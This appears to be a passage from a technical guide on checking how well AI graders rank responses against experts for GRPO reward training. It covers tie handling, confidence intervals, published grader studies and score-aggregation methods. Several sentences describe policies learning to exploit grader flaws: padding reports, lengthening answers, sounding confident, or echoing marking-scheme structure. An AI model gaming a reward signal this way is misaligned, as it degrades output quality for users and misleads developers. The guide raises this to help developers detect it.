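Developers should decide how to score groups where τ-b is undefined before they see any results. Deutsch and colleagues point out that scoring these groups as 0 penalizes a grader for tying responses that the experts also tied. Treating two cases separately avoids most of this penalty. If the experts separated some of the responses and the grader tied them all, 0 is fair, because the grader's tied scores provide no training signal. If the experts tied all the responses, τ-b is undefined for every grader, and the developer should leave the group out and report separately how often the grader tied it too. The scoring rule can affect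 the average more than the choice of grader does. A grader that ties everything on 40 of 100 prompts and has a τ-b of 0.50 on the rest averages 0.50 if those 40 are left out and 0.30 if they count as 0.

### Confidence intervals

Results for the same prompt can be far from independent. In Xin's data, the checkers' errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. For estimating an error rate, eight answers to one problem therefore gave only about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent answers. Some of this correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

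Resampling whole prompts, known as the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the dependence whatever its source. From a test set of 200 prompts, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each one. It recalculates the measure, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare two graders, it calculates the difference between them on each draw, so both are measured on the same prompts.

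Landesberg's audit used this method on 5,000 prompts. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (interval 0.23 to 0.30), and the average τ-b was 0.26 (interval 0.24 to 0.28). Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a test on 100 similar prompts would give intervals about seven times as wide. The interval for the correlation would then run from about 0.05 to 0.49, which is too wide to show whether the grader is useful.

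Small differences in Kendall's τ are hard to interpret without intervals. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 435 proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 had an average error of 0.96 ± 0.12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger error, 1.34 ± 0.15 points, but a higher τ, 0.529 compared with o3's 0.502. The results table gives no margins for τ, so it doesn't show whether Gemini really ranks the proofs better.

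### When experts call a tie

Ordinary pair agreement leaves out pairs that the experts tied, so it doesn't measure how the grader scores them. If the grader gives different scores to two responses that experts consider equally good, GRPO gives them different advantages for no good reason.

Tied pairs are common when responses are good. In the 2022 English–German data, professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source sentence tied. In most of these pairs, neither translation had any errors.

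In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, humans score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reverses one of the 15 pairs. Metric B scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it breaks the ties in all six pairs that the humans tied.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair agreement, human ties left out | 89% | 100% |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
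| Pair accuracy, human ties included | 93% | 60% |

Suppose these scores were rewards, with higher scores better. The human scores would give each of the four equal translations an advantage of −0.65. Metric B would give them −1.46, −0.88, −0.29 and +0.29, so training would reinforce one of them and discourage the other three by very different amounts. Metric A would swap the advantages of the two best translations but keep every sign correct. Metric A is therefore a much better grader for GRPO, and only the last row of the table shows this clearly.

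That row uses the measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose:

pair accuracy = (C + T_both) / (all pairs)

T_both is the number of pairs that both the experts and the metric tie. The measure is always defined, even when every score is equal. The paper also suggests reporting what fraction of the metric's ties are also ties for the experts, and what fraction of the experts' ties are also ties for the metric.

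Pair accuracy also penalizes metrics with finely graded scores, because they almost never produce an exact tie. On the English–German data, Metric-X scored only 32.5%, while a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 53.4%. Deutsch and colleagues added tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. A program tries every gap between scores in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. With a threshold of 0.04, Metric-X rose to 60.5%, the best of all the metrics but only about seven points above the dummy. Any report of pair accuracy should include the dummy's score as a baseline.

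A threshold may not carry over to new data. For the metric BLEURT-20, applying one year's threshold to the other year's English–German data changed accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not carry over, probably because 23% of pairs tied in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues chose each threshold on the test data to compare metrics fairly. This makes each metric look slightly better than it would on new data.

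A more basic limit of tie calibration for GRPO is that it changes the evaluation but not the rewards. Training still uses the small gaps below the threshold, and in a group of similar responses, dividing by the standard deviation can turn them into large advantages. Calibrated accuracy measures how well a grader can distinguish real differences from negligible ones, but uncalibrated accuracy better reflects the rewards used in training.

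Experts may tie two responses that differ in quality because their scale was coarse or they missed the difference. The developer can check whether the grader's preferences among tied pairs follow a pattern. If the grader prefers the longer response in 80% of tied pairs, the policy is likely to learn to write longer responses, whereas random preferences would mostly cancel out over many prompts.

### How good is good enough

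Landesberg offers rough thresholds for best-of-4 selection.

| Target recovery | Within-prompt correlation needed | Pair agreement needed, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.76 | 69% |

By this guide, selection starts to be worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.4. The thresholds fit the two best of the five graders in Landesberg's comparison quite well, but they overestimate recovery for weaker ones. The grader in the main audit had a correlation of 0.27, yet it recovered less than the 25% that the guide predicts for a correlation of 0.17. In the 24-prompt pilot, where all the responses came from one model as they do in GRPO, the correlation was 0.29 and the recovery was 2.2%.

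Even accurate thresholds for best-of-4 would not apply directly to training, because best-of-n selection uses only the top response, whereas GRPO also learns from the bad ones. The grader that gave six responses 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0 would be little help in choosing the best response, but training on its scores would still make the policy less likely to produce responses like the worst one.

Errors also affect selection and training differently. In selection, each bad choice reaches a user. Training combines thousands of groups, so independent errors partly cancel, and a grader with a correlation of 0.2 might still improve the policy, only more slowly. But a grader with a correlation of 0.8 can do harm if the remaining disagreement comes from a consistent preference for confident answers, because that error doesn't cancel and the policy will learn to sound confident. Landesberg trained no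 models, so we can't tell from the thresholds which of these effects is larger.

A better standard is the experts' own agreement with one another on the same measure, which indicates how much room for improvement the grader has. A validation report should state:

- the policy checkpoint that produced the responses, the number of prompts and the group size
- pair agreement with ties counted as half, the tie rate, and pair agreement with ties dropped
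- average τ-b, with the number of undefined groups and the rule for handling them
- advantage-sign agreement, with the treatment of zeros, or top-choice accuracy and recovery if the grader will select responses
- the share of groups with all scores equal, for the grader and for the experts
- the experts' tie rate, and pair accuracy with those ties included, next to the score for tying every pair
- the same measures between experts, with close and easy pairs shown separately
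- 95% intervals from resampling whole prompts

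## What tests against experts have found

AI graders rank responses to the same prompt best when they use the same detailed marking scheme as the experts and the responses differ widely in quality. Competition mathematics meets both conditions, and one grader picked the best of sixteen proofs nearly as well as experts did. Graders have done little better than guessing on medical reviews and on creative writing matched in quality.

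### Low error, poor order

Ma and colleagues collected 145 competition problems and, for each problem, one proof from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini drafted a marking scheme for every problem, and five experts with competition experience used it as a guide to mark the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

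Six models then graded the same proofs with different supporting material. In the table, bias is how much a grader's marks exceed the experts' on average, and τ-b is averaged over problems.

| Grader | Material | Mean error | Bias | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Marking scheme | 1.02 | −0.18 | 0.536 |
| o3 | Scheme and reference solution | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.502 |
| o3 | Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 0.477 |
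| o3 | Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scheme and reference solution | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Marking scheme | 1.14 | +0.15 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Neither | 2.11 | +1.50 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | Scheme and reference solution | 2.20 | +1.82 | 0.479 |

Adding the reference solution moved Gemini's marks further from the experts' but brought its ranking of the proofs closer to theirs. Both can happen because Gemini's marks were about half a point higher with the reference solution, which raises the error but doesn't change the ranking within a problem if every proof gains equally. Telling Gemini to follow the marking scheme strictly had the opposite effect, lowering its error from 1.34 to 1.23 and its τ-b from 0.529 to 0.475.

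Differences this small could be noise. Each problem's three proofs make only three pairs, so without ties its τ-b can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1. When Ma and colleagues ran the o3 grader five times, its average τ-b had a standard deviation of 0.022, so two runs of the same grader typically differ by about 0.03, close to Gemini's gain of 0.04 from the reference solution. GPT-4o is a firmer example because its error was twice that of o3 with the scheme alone, a difference far outside the margins, yet the two had almost the same τ-b.

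The test may underrate how well some graders would work in training. Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and DeepSeek's 0.45 points too high, but scored o3's almost without bias. Each problem had one proof from each model, so these uneven biases distorted Gemini's ranking. In a GRPO group, every response comes from the same policy, so the bias would be similar for each response and would largely cancel out. But mixing proofs from three models may also have made them easier to rank.

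Averaging several runs helped more. Single o3 runs had an average τ-b of 0.509, while the mean of five runs had 0.578, better than the best single run (0.540). The median of the five had a τ-b of 0.540, although its error was slightly lower than the mean's (0.926 compared with 0.940). Ties probably explain much of the gap in τ-b between the mean and the median. The median of five whole-number marks is a whole number, but their mean can fall on any fifth of a point, so it can separate proofs that the median ties. Ma and colleagues used the median in their best-of-16 test. On these figures, the mean would suit group-relative training better.

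### The best of sixteen

That test comes closer to a GRPO group because all the proofs came from one model. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts divided the marking of all 464. For each problem, ProofGrader picked the proof it marked highest, using the median mark from five o3 runs that were given the marking scheme and a reference solution. By the experts' marks, its picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7. The picks of a grader that could only call a proof correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and the proofs the experts marked highest averaged 4.62.

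ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the correct/incorrect grader and the experts. This measure differs slightly from recovery, which starts from a random pick, but the result is still far higher than the 2.2% recovery in Landesberg's pilot, where one model also wrote all the responses. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher result is that the proofs varied so much in quality. The experts' choices were more than two points better than the correct/incorrect grader's.

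ProofGrader also beat two methods that compared proofs in pairs, a full tournament and a knockout. For 16 proofs, the full tournament takes 120 comparisons and the knockout takes 15, while ProofGrader needed 80 separate gradings.

With only 29 problems, the margin of error on an average mark is about 0.9 points if the marks of the chosen proofs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across problems. Comparing methods on the same problems narrows this margin, but small differences between methods would still be uncertain.

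A more serious limit is that the experts marked the proofs with the same schemes that ProofGrader received. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the 145-problem set, its agreement with the experts dropped, even when the same model had written it. The 4.14 therefore measures how well a grader can apply the experts' own scheme. If a developer's experts judge without the rubric, the grader will probably match them less closely.

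ProofGrader's mistakes could also matter more in training than in selection. It sometimes gave too many marks to proofs that echoed the structure of the marking scheme, or that built sophisticated arguments around a false claim. o3 was not rewarded for writing such proofs, but a model trained on ProofGrader's marks would be.

### Leniency in other tests

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 840 proofs by 14 models. The models' average marks from the grader and from experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. In a second test, graders sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four categories of roughly equal size. The best grader, o3, chose the right category 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Luong and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests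 to averaging over 30 problems in the first, which smooths out individual mistakes, and to the lack of reference solutions and guidelines in the second. Neither test measured whether graders rank proofs of the same problem as experts do.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of experts when grading single proofs. The researchers took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and inserted errors worth a chosen number of points, which gave 48 solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each mark by the square of its distance from the expert's. Two experts reached 0.76. The models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme.

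Weighted kappa also penalizes leniency, which doesn't affect GRPO. With a majority vote over 16 gradings, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave marks that were 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues then tried a method in which the model argues for each possible mark and then judges the arguments. This removed most of the leniency, though it made Qwen too harsh, and raised the three models' kappas by 0.07 to 0.27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bias hardly changed, and its kappa rose by only 0.02. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting the overall level of the marks. All seven of the study's measures pool solutions to different problems, so they don't show whether the models got better at ranking solutions to the same problem.

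*SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes a more extreme example, a Polish study in which a grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three. Nobody could use this grader to decide who passes. It might still have ranked the three correctly, but its scores spanned five points, compared with 29 for the examiners', so small random errors could have changed the order.

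### Clinical notes near full marks

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, a product that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employs or contracts four of the researchers. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians wrote separate rubrics and o3 wrote a third. Seven versions of Hyperscribe produced ten notes per case, and a language model scored every note against all three rubrics. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the notes within each case.

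| Hyperscribe versions | Median score | τ between the two clinicians' rubrics | τ between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

According to Shah and colleagues, clinicians agreed less with each other as the notes improved because the scores clustered near the maximum, which made the notes harder to rank. This clustering should also have lowered o3's agreement with the clinicians, but that agreement rose slightly, so the researchers conclude that o3's rubrics became better at ranking notes.

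The first effect is plausible because at least a quarter of the scores in the last three versions were 100%, so ties were probably common. Measures of agreement can also fall even when evaluators are as consistent as before. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), twelve AI graders scored answers to several sets of questions. On a set without rubrics, the graders' scores were about as far apart as usual, but a reliability coefficient was 0.47, compared with 0.94 or more on the other sets. The coefficient was low because it measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, and the graders found very little difference between the answers in this set.

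But responses with similar scores may still differ in quality. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Qwen models scored most solutions near 10. The rubrics or the scoring model in the clinical study may also have missed differences that a clinician would have seen.

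The second effect is hard to accept because the AI-written rubrics could not have improved between versions of Hyperscribe. o3 wrote one rubric per case, 823 in all, and the same rubrics were used for every version, so only the notes changed. One possible explanation is that the later notes differed mainly on points that both kinds of rubric covered, since every rubric had to include a criterion for completeness and another for not repeating the chart. Ties may also have contributed, since the study doesn't specify how its τ treats them.

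Comparing the two columns of τ is also problematic because neither is based on a clinician's own ranking of the ten notes. The "clinician–clinician" figure compares two clinicians' criteria as applied by one language model. If that model gave longer notes higher scores, it could do so under all three rubrics and raise every τ in the table.

The clinicians' direct judgments were much more limited. Each clinician compared three to five notes for a case and named the best and the worst. Shah and colleagues then accepted the clinician's rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three runs was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Shah and colleagues cite a median gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst notes as evidence that the rubrics capture clinical judgment, but some of that gap is guaranteed because they discarded the rubrics that failed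 to separate the two.

o3's rubrics did not have to pass this test. Counting how often they scored the clinician's best note above the worst would have compared them with a real clinical judgment. Without that count, the τ of 0.42 to 0.46 shows that o3's criteria and a clinician's give fairly similar orders when the same model applies them. It doesn't show that an AI grader ranks notes as well as a clinician does.

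In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), AI graders agreed well with an expert on the best and worst school biology answers and less well on those in the middle. Responses near the top may still be hard to rank, because agreement on marks is easy at the ends of a scale. For example, two graders who give the same ten answers full marks agree perfectly without ranking any of them.

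### Research reports and professional work

*The Alien Space of Science* compared GPT-5.5's grading of ten pairs of research reports with direct judgments from fifty people with graduate degrees. Each person compared one pair, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other (68% versus 58%), and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

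The expert-ceiling formula gives each expert an accuracy of 70%, which would make a majority of five right about 84% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore match the majority on about eight out of ten pairs. But a grader only as accurate as a single expert would match it on eight or more about 23% of the time, so ten pairs are too few to tell the two graders apart.

*GDPval* (2025) tested the kind of work a professional might hand to a client, across a range of occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and took over an hour per comparison on average. An AI grader trained for the purpose agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one piece in every pair is better and errors are independent, these figures imply that the grader is right about 75% of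 the time and an expert about 82%.

Agreement is much higher on single criteria. *MKA* (2026), a more recent test on professional tasks, reports that its grader gave the same verdict as a person on 96.2% of criteria, and that people agreed with each other on 99.8%, compared with 71% in GDPval. Experts can agree on whether a report includes a cash-flow forecast but disagree about which of two reports is better. However, the tasks and graders also differ from GDPval's, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of judging single criteria instead of whole products.

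Lawyers may disagree even more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practicing attorneys compared answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Two attorneys comparing the same two levels on the same task favored the same level only 55.3% of the time. Some of that disagreement arose because they often read different answers. If the 55.3% came from attorneys reading the same answers, the formula would limit a perfect grader to about 66% agreement with a single attorney.

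Much of the evidence for business and medicine consists of correlations. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.54 between human and automated scores, with 40% of the automated scores within ten percentage points of the human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies with correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. The lowest correlations were mostly for open-ended counseling and for clinical texts scored on several dimensions. The review treats correlation as a sign that graders preserve the experts' order, but a pooled correlation doesn't establish that they preserve it among responses to the same prompt.

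### Long documents and matched writing

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how graders order responses to the same prompt. It tests eight graders drawn from seven models, one of which was run both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the average share of pairs on which the graders matched the human judgments, counting a tie as a match only if both the grader and the humans judged it a tie.

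| Documents | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports in plain text | 55% | 71% |
| Research reports with original layout, tables and figures | 42% | 48% |
| Computer science surveys, judged on structure | 55% | 62% |
| The same surveys, judged on content | 58% | 49% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% |
| Medical reviews, judged on insight | 52% | 48% |

Rubrics helped most with the plain-text reports, which experts had scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Rubrics made the graders worse at judging the content of surveys and the insight in medical reviews. Chen and colleagues count a grader's tie as an error when the experts preferred one document. They also count it as an error when a grader refuses to answer or the documents exceed its length limit. The figures below 50% therefore do not necessarily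 mean that graders reversed the experts' order.

Individual graders differed widely around these averages. In the survey data, doctoral researchers had ranked four surveys on each of 41 topics, one written by people and three by AI systems. When graders ordered the surveys by content without a rubric, the average τ-b was 0.73 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −0.05 for GPT-5.2. With a rubric, GPT-5.2's average was −0.29, so its order tended to be the reverse of the experts'. GPT-5.2 had been the best of the five graders in Landesberg's comparison on chat prompts. Although the labels in that comparison did not come from experts, the contrast is a good reason to test a grader on the material it will score in training.

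Some errors came from rewarding coverage over substance. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. The grader Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. If the grader made the same mistake consistently, a policy trained on its scores would learn to pad its reports.

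The creative writing pairs lack many such cues because their source, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), matched the two texts in each pair for length and screened out grammatical and factual errors. Professional evaluators scored creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three preferred the same text by a clear margin. Chen and colleagues used 263 of these pairs, and the best grader, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, chose the text the evaluators preferred 64% of the time.

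Agreement can be higher when the stories are less closely matched. *LitBench* (2025) took its labels from Reddit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 73% of them without special training. A reward model trained on those labels did better on the Reddit stories, but disagreed with people on 40% of newly generated pairs.

Some of the graders' difficulty with the matched pairs came from the order in which they read the two texts. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a grader chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 58% and 56%. Such a pair counts as half right because one of the two choices must be correct. If neither grader called any ties, DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text both times,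 and Kimi on 57%. The DeepSeek figure is rough because it covers only about 100 pairs. A developer who treats contradictory verdicts as ties would get few preferences from DeepSeek, most of them right, and many from Kimi that are only slightly better than chance.

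## Improving a grader that ties or misorders responses

A developer whose grader matches expert rankings poorly should look at the pairs it got wrong before changing anything. The grader may tie responses that experts can tell apart, consistently score the worse response much higher, or give the same text a different score on each run. A finer scoring scale can break ties, but it won't fix pairs that the grader ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. Averaging several runs makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes on every run.

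### Finding the fault

To diagnose the problem quickly, a developer can take pairs where the experts clearly prefer one response and grade each response five times. If the preferred response wins on some runs and loses on others, the problem is noise. If it loses every time, the developer can read the verdicts on the individual criteria. If those verdicts are wrong, the likely problem is the grader, which may need clearer instructions or a stronger model. If they are correct but add up to the wrong order, the rubric probably omits or underweights something the experts valued.

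A grader's scores for the same response can vary a lot between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 graders score each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent graders gave their most common rating on 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent on 40% to 50%. Regrading identical text doesn't show how much scores change with presentation, so the developer should also grade reordered and reformatted versions of the same response.

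To find out why a grader ties, the developer can show it two tied responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 3,662 pairs that it had tied when scoring responses separately, although the reference scores differed. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of them, and its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore rank most of these pairs correctly, but scoring responses one at a time had hidden this ability. If its choices had been right only half the time, a finer scale would have broken the ties at random.

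Recalibrating the scores with a curve that always rises leaves every reversal and tie in place. Recalibration can change the order only if it also uses something besides the score, such as response length.

Landesberg tried adding response length for five graders. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average because length broke ties, but pair agreement fell by 3.7 points. Pair agreement excludes ties, so some of the fall may come from hard pairs that were previously tied and are now counted. Either way, breaking ties by length is a bad idea in training, because the policy would learn to change the length of its responses instead of their quality.

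### Scores from the grader's probabilities

A language model produces text by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. When a grader prints "8", it may have given 8 a probability of only 60%, with the rest on 7 and 9. The printed score discards this information, and an expected score keeps it:

expected score = Σ k · p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of rating k, and the sum runs over the whole scale. Suppose a grader gives one response 7 with probability 0.3, 8 with 0.6 and 9 with 0.1, and gives another response the same ratings with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. It would most often print 8 for both, but the expected scores are 7.8 and 8.2. The calculation needs no extra calls to the grader and removes sampling noise, since the expected score is the average that repeated gradings would approach.

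Using a longer rating scale is a simpler way to reduce ties, but it works less well. The table compares two scales on 5,000 pairs from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

| Grader | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Agreement, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
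| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

The ten-point scale halved InternLM's ties but did not improve its agreement, so the new distinctions were no better than chance. Only Llama gained from the longer scale.

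Expected scores did better than printed scores for most graders. The next table gives average accuracy over ten sets of response pairs, with ties in the printed scores broken at random. It also gives the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ordering of 22 models' responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

| Grader | Pair accuracy, printed score | Pair accuracy, expected score | Rank correlation, printed score | Rank correlation, expected score |
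|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

A developer has to test the method on the particular grader. Qwen3 14B's printed ratings were as good as Phi-4's, but its expected scores tended to reverse the reference order. A fifth grader, Prometheus, didn't follow the instruction to output only a rating, so it had no usable probabilities. For both Qwen and Prometheus, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations recovered a useful order (correlations of up to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.38 for Prometheus), but this requires labeled pairs and access to the model's internals. These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in a GRPO group, because the reference rankings came from a language model and responses from 22 models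 differ more than responses from one policy.

Expected scores can also make training worse. They almost never tie, so a group in which every response would have received an 8 now has scores like 7.98 and 8.01, and GRPO enlarges these small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If those differences are mostly noise, training on them does more harm than the ties did.

A developer who can't read the probabilities can approximate the expected score by averaging repeated gradings, which also improved the ranking of mathematical proofs. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. That shortcut suits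 best-of-n selection, but GRPO needs good scores for the lower responses too. In a test on 300 prompts, accuracy fell from 39% to 35% when the grader reasoned before scoring.

### Unequal influence among criteria

Graders that judge one criterion at a time can use probabilities in the same way. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No":

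D = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

A score of 0 means the two answers were equally likely. The response's total is the average of D over its K criteria. This breaks most ties, but it gives some criteria far more influence than others, even when their official weights are equal.

Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain, Δ_k, as its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. A grader's scores might differ widely depending on whether a response includes a phone number, but only slightly depending on whether its tone is reassuring. The phone number criterion then has a larger gain and affects the total score more. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the gains on one dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Each gain multiplies the weight set in the rubric, so a criterion with a weight of 3 and a gain of 5 has less influence than one with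 a weight of 1 and a gain of 20.

The difference between two responses' totals splits exactly into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E

B is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K. It equals the score difference if all criteria have the same gain and the grader makes no errors. G is the effect of unequal gains. It is positive if the response that meets more criteria also meets the high-gain ones, and negative if the other response meets them. E is the remaining error, which comes from individual scores that deviate from the grader's usual score for a met or unmet criterion.

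An invented group of two responses and three criteria shows how G can reverse an order.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1, which meets criteria 2 and 3 | −6 | 6 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Response 2, which meets criterion 1 | 25 | −6 | −6 | 4.33 |

Every yes-or-no verdict is right, and response 1 meets more criteria, but response 2 gets the higher total. The gains are 31, 12 and 11, which average 18. B is therefore 18/3 = 6 in favor of response 1. G is −8.67, because response 2 meets the criterion with the largest gain. E is zero in a group this small, so the total difference is 6 − 8.67 = −2.67. In real data, too, Mistral-7B correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when G was positive but 86.4% when it was negative.

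Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that responses meeting it averaged 1 and the others averaged 0, but this made the ranking worse, even though they used the correct verdicts, which a developer would not have during training. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ordered entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. For a larger grader, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0% on a harder dataset. Rescaling equalizes the gains, which sets G to zero, but it also divides each criterion's errors by its gain. An error of 1 point becomes 0.05 on a criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.5 on a criterion with a gain of 2. A small gain often means that the grader can barely tell whether responses meet the criterion, so rescaling gives more influence to the least reliable verdicts.

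Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point that puts the scores closest to their clusters' medians. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that median. In the example, the medians are −6 and 6, so the 25 becomes 6, response 2's average drops to −2, and response 1 ranks first. Scores between the medians don't change, so verdicts the grader is unsure of can still break ties.

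The table shows the share of groups with every pair in the right order. A tie between responses that should differ counts as an error.

| Score for each criterion | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of yes | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Raw score D | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
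| Clipped score | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving up yes-or-no verdicts, and clipping adds much less. On PointRubric with Mistral-7B, clipping raised the share of groups in the right order from 75.3% to 77.2%, which is eight more groups out of 417. With Qwen, it added two. Just replacing Mistral with Qwen raised the raw score's result by almost ten percentage points. Across the four tests, clipping only the high scores put 1,004 groups in the right order, about as many as the 1,007 from clipping both ends.

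"Right order" here means the order by number of criteria met, which may differ from an expert's. An answer that meets seven minor criteria ranks above one that meets six important ones. On RubricHub-6, a model supplied the correct verdicts, and the responses were chosen to meet different numbers of criteria. The experiment therefore measures how faithfully a total reflects the rubric. If the rubric leaves out what experts care about, no method of totaling its criteria can correct the omission.

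In a small training test, clipping helped more than these rankings would suggest. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO three times on each kind of score, with Qwen3.6-27B as the grader. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping, possibly because clipping also changes the spacing of the totals. A single raw score of 25 can dominate a group's standard deviation and shrink the other responses' advantages, even if it doesn't change their order.

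### Criteria that every response meets

When most responses meet every criterion, the remedy is a more demanding rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft criteria after seeing eight sample responses to the prompt. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. In the chest-pain rubric, "advises emergency evaluation" might become "gives this advice in the first sentence" and "tells the person not to drive themselves". The process discards near-duplicates and any criterion that favors a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It stops after rejecting a set number of the model's proposals.

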